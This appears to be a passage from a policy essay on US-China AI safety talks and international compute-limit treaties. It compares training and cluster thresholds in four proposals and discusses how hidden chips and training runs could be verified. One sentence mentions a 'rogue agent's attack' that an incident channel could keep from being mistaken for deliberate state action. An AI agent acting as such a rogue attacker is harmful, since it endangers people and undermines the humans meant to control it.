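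The US and Chinese leaders agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks. When they met again in Shenzhen on November 19, they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The US also planned to exchange methods of testing models before release. The reporting channel could keep either country from mistaking a rogue agent's attack for a deliberate one, but it doesn't limit training in either country. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

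### From a domestic law to a treaty

Another reply is that the US cannot negotiate a limit it has no means of enforcing at home. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that countries first regulate their own large training runs. An international agency, modeled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, would then check those national systems, and only countries that passed could import advanced chips. A US registry of chips and training runs would give the agency's inspectors records to check.

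This plan conflicts with the use of export controls to stay ahead. Belfield would reward countries for joining by giving them access to chips, but the defense bill would withhold the best chips from China whatever safety rules it adopted. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described the problem to KPBS from Beijing's side, asking what cooperation on safety would look like while the US restricted China's computing power. Congress could reduce the conflict by letting the president relax the controls in return for inspections.

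### Why treaty proposals differ a thousandfold

Koopmanschap and Barten compared the compute limits in four international agreements proposed in 2025: *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues), *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre).

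| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Training licensed or monitored above | Cluster speed prohibited above | Clusters licensed or monitored above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | No limit given | 16 H100 chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No limit given | No limit given | No limit given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s |
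| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s |

A ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP would have covered DeepSeek-V3 in 2024. It makes sense for someone who thinks better methods could soon make a run of that size dangerous and would rather forbid harmless models than risk missing a harmful one. A ban above 10^27 FLOP would allow a run twice as large as Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Its supporters must assume that the intolerable danger lies beyond today's models and that licensing can handle models below the limit.

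Progress in training methods also reduces the thousandfold difference. If methods improve tenfold a year, three years of progress cancel it out.

Scher and colleagues also set a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on training done after the initial run. This looks prudent given a projection, cited by Qian, that such training will take up 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute by late 2026, up from about 5% in early 2024.

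Aguirre and Miotti et al. propose the same limit on the total computation used to train a model, 10^27 operations, but different limits on the speed of computing clusters. At full theoretical speed, the largest cluster Aguirre allows would reach that total in 116 days. The largest cluster Miotti et al. allow would need more than three years, which would give inspectors much longer to notice a violation.

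### Checking another state

A US regulator can demand invoices, question employees and go to court. American inspectors in China could do only what the Chinese government allowed, and that government might itself be hiding a training run. Under a shared limit, each country would have to show the other that it had no large stock of undeclared chips, including in military data centers. The US would have to accept Chinese inspectors on the same terms.

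Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites is the part of an agreement most likely to fail as the limit falls. Outsiders cannot rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government actively conceals it, and a site with 100 chips fits in a shipping container. At 40% utilization, 10,000 hidden chips could exceed a limit of 10^24 FLOP in three days but would need eight years to exceed one of 10^27. A lower limit may be safer if everyone obeys it, but it is much harder to verify.

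Tracking new chips is more promising. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips each involve only one to three companies, while each item on the nuclear export control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide. Tracking would not cover chips already sold, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million of those could remain untraced.

Inspectors also need equipment that both sides trust. A Chinese inspector who wanted to repeat part of an American training run would need a computer that neither government could secretly alter or use to steal the model. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". They think physical inspections could start immediately if governments allowed them, but most of the other methods they studied need years of research. One simpler option is to restrict the data connections between groups of chips, so that each group could still run models for customers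 but could not be used in a large training run. If no method satisfied both sides, each could switch off its chips and let the other's inspectors confirm it, but this would also stop any useful work the chips were doing.

The two governments would also need to agree on what happens after a violation. They could demand that the violator delete the model, but Barnett points out that nobody could prove that every copy was gone. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.
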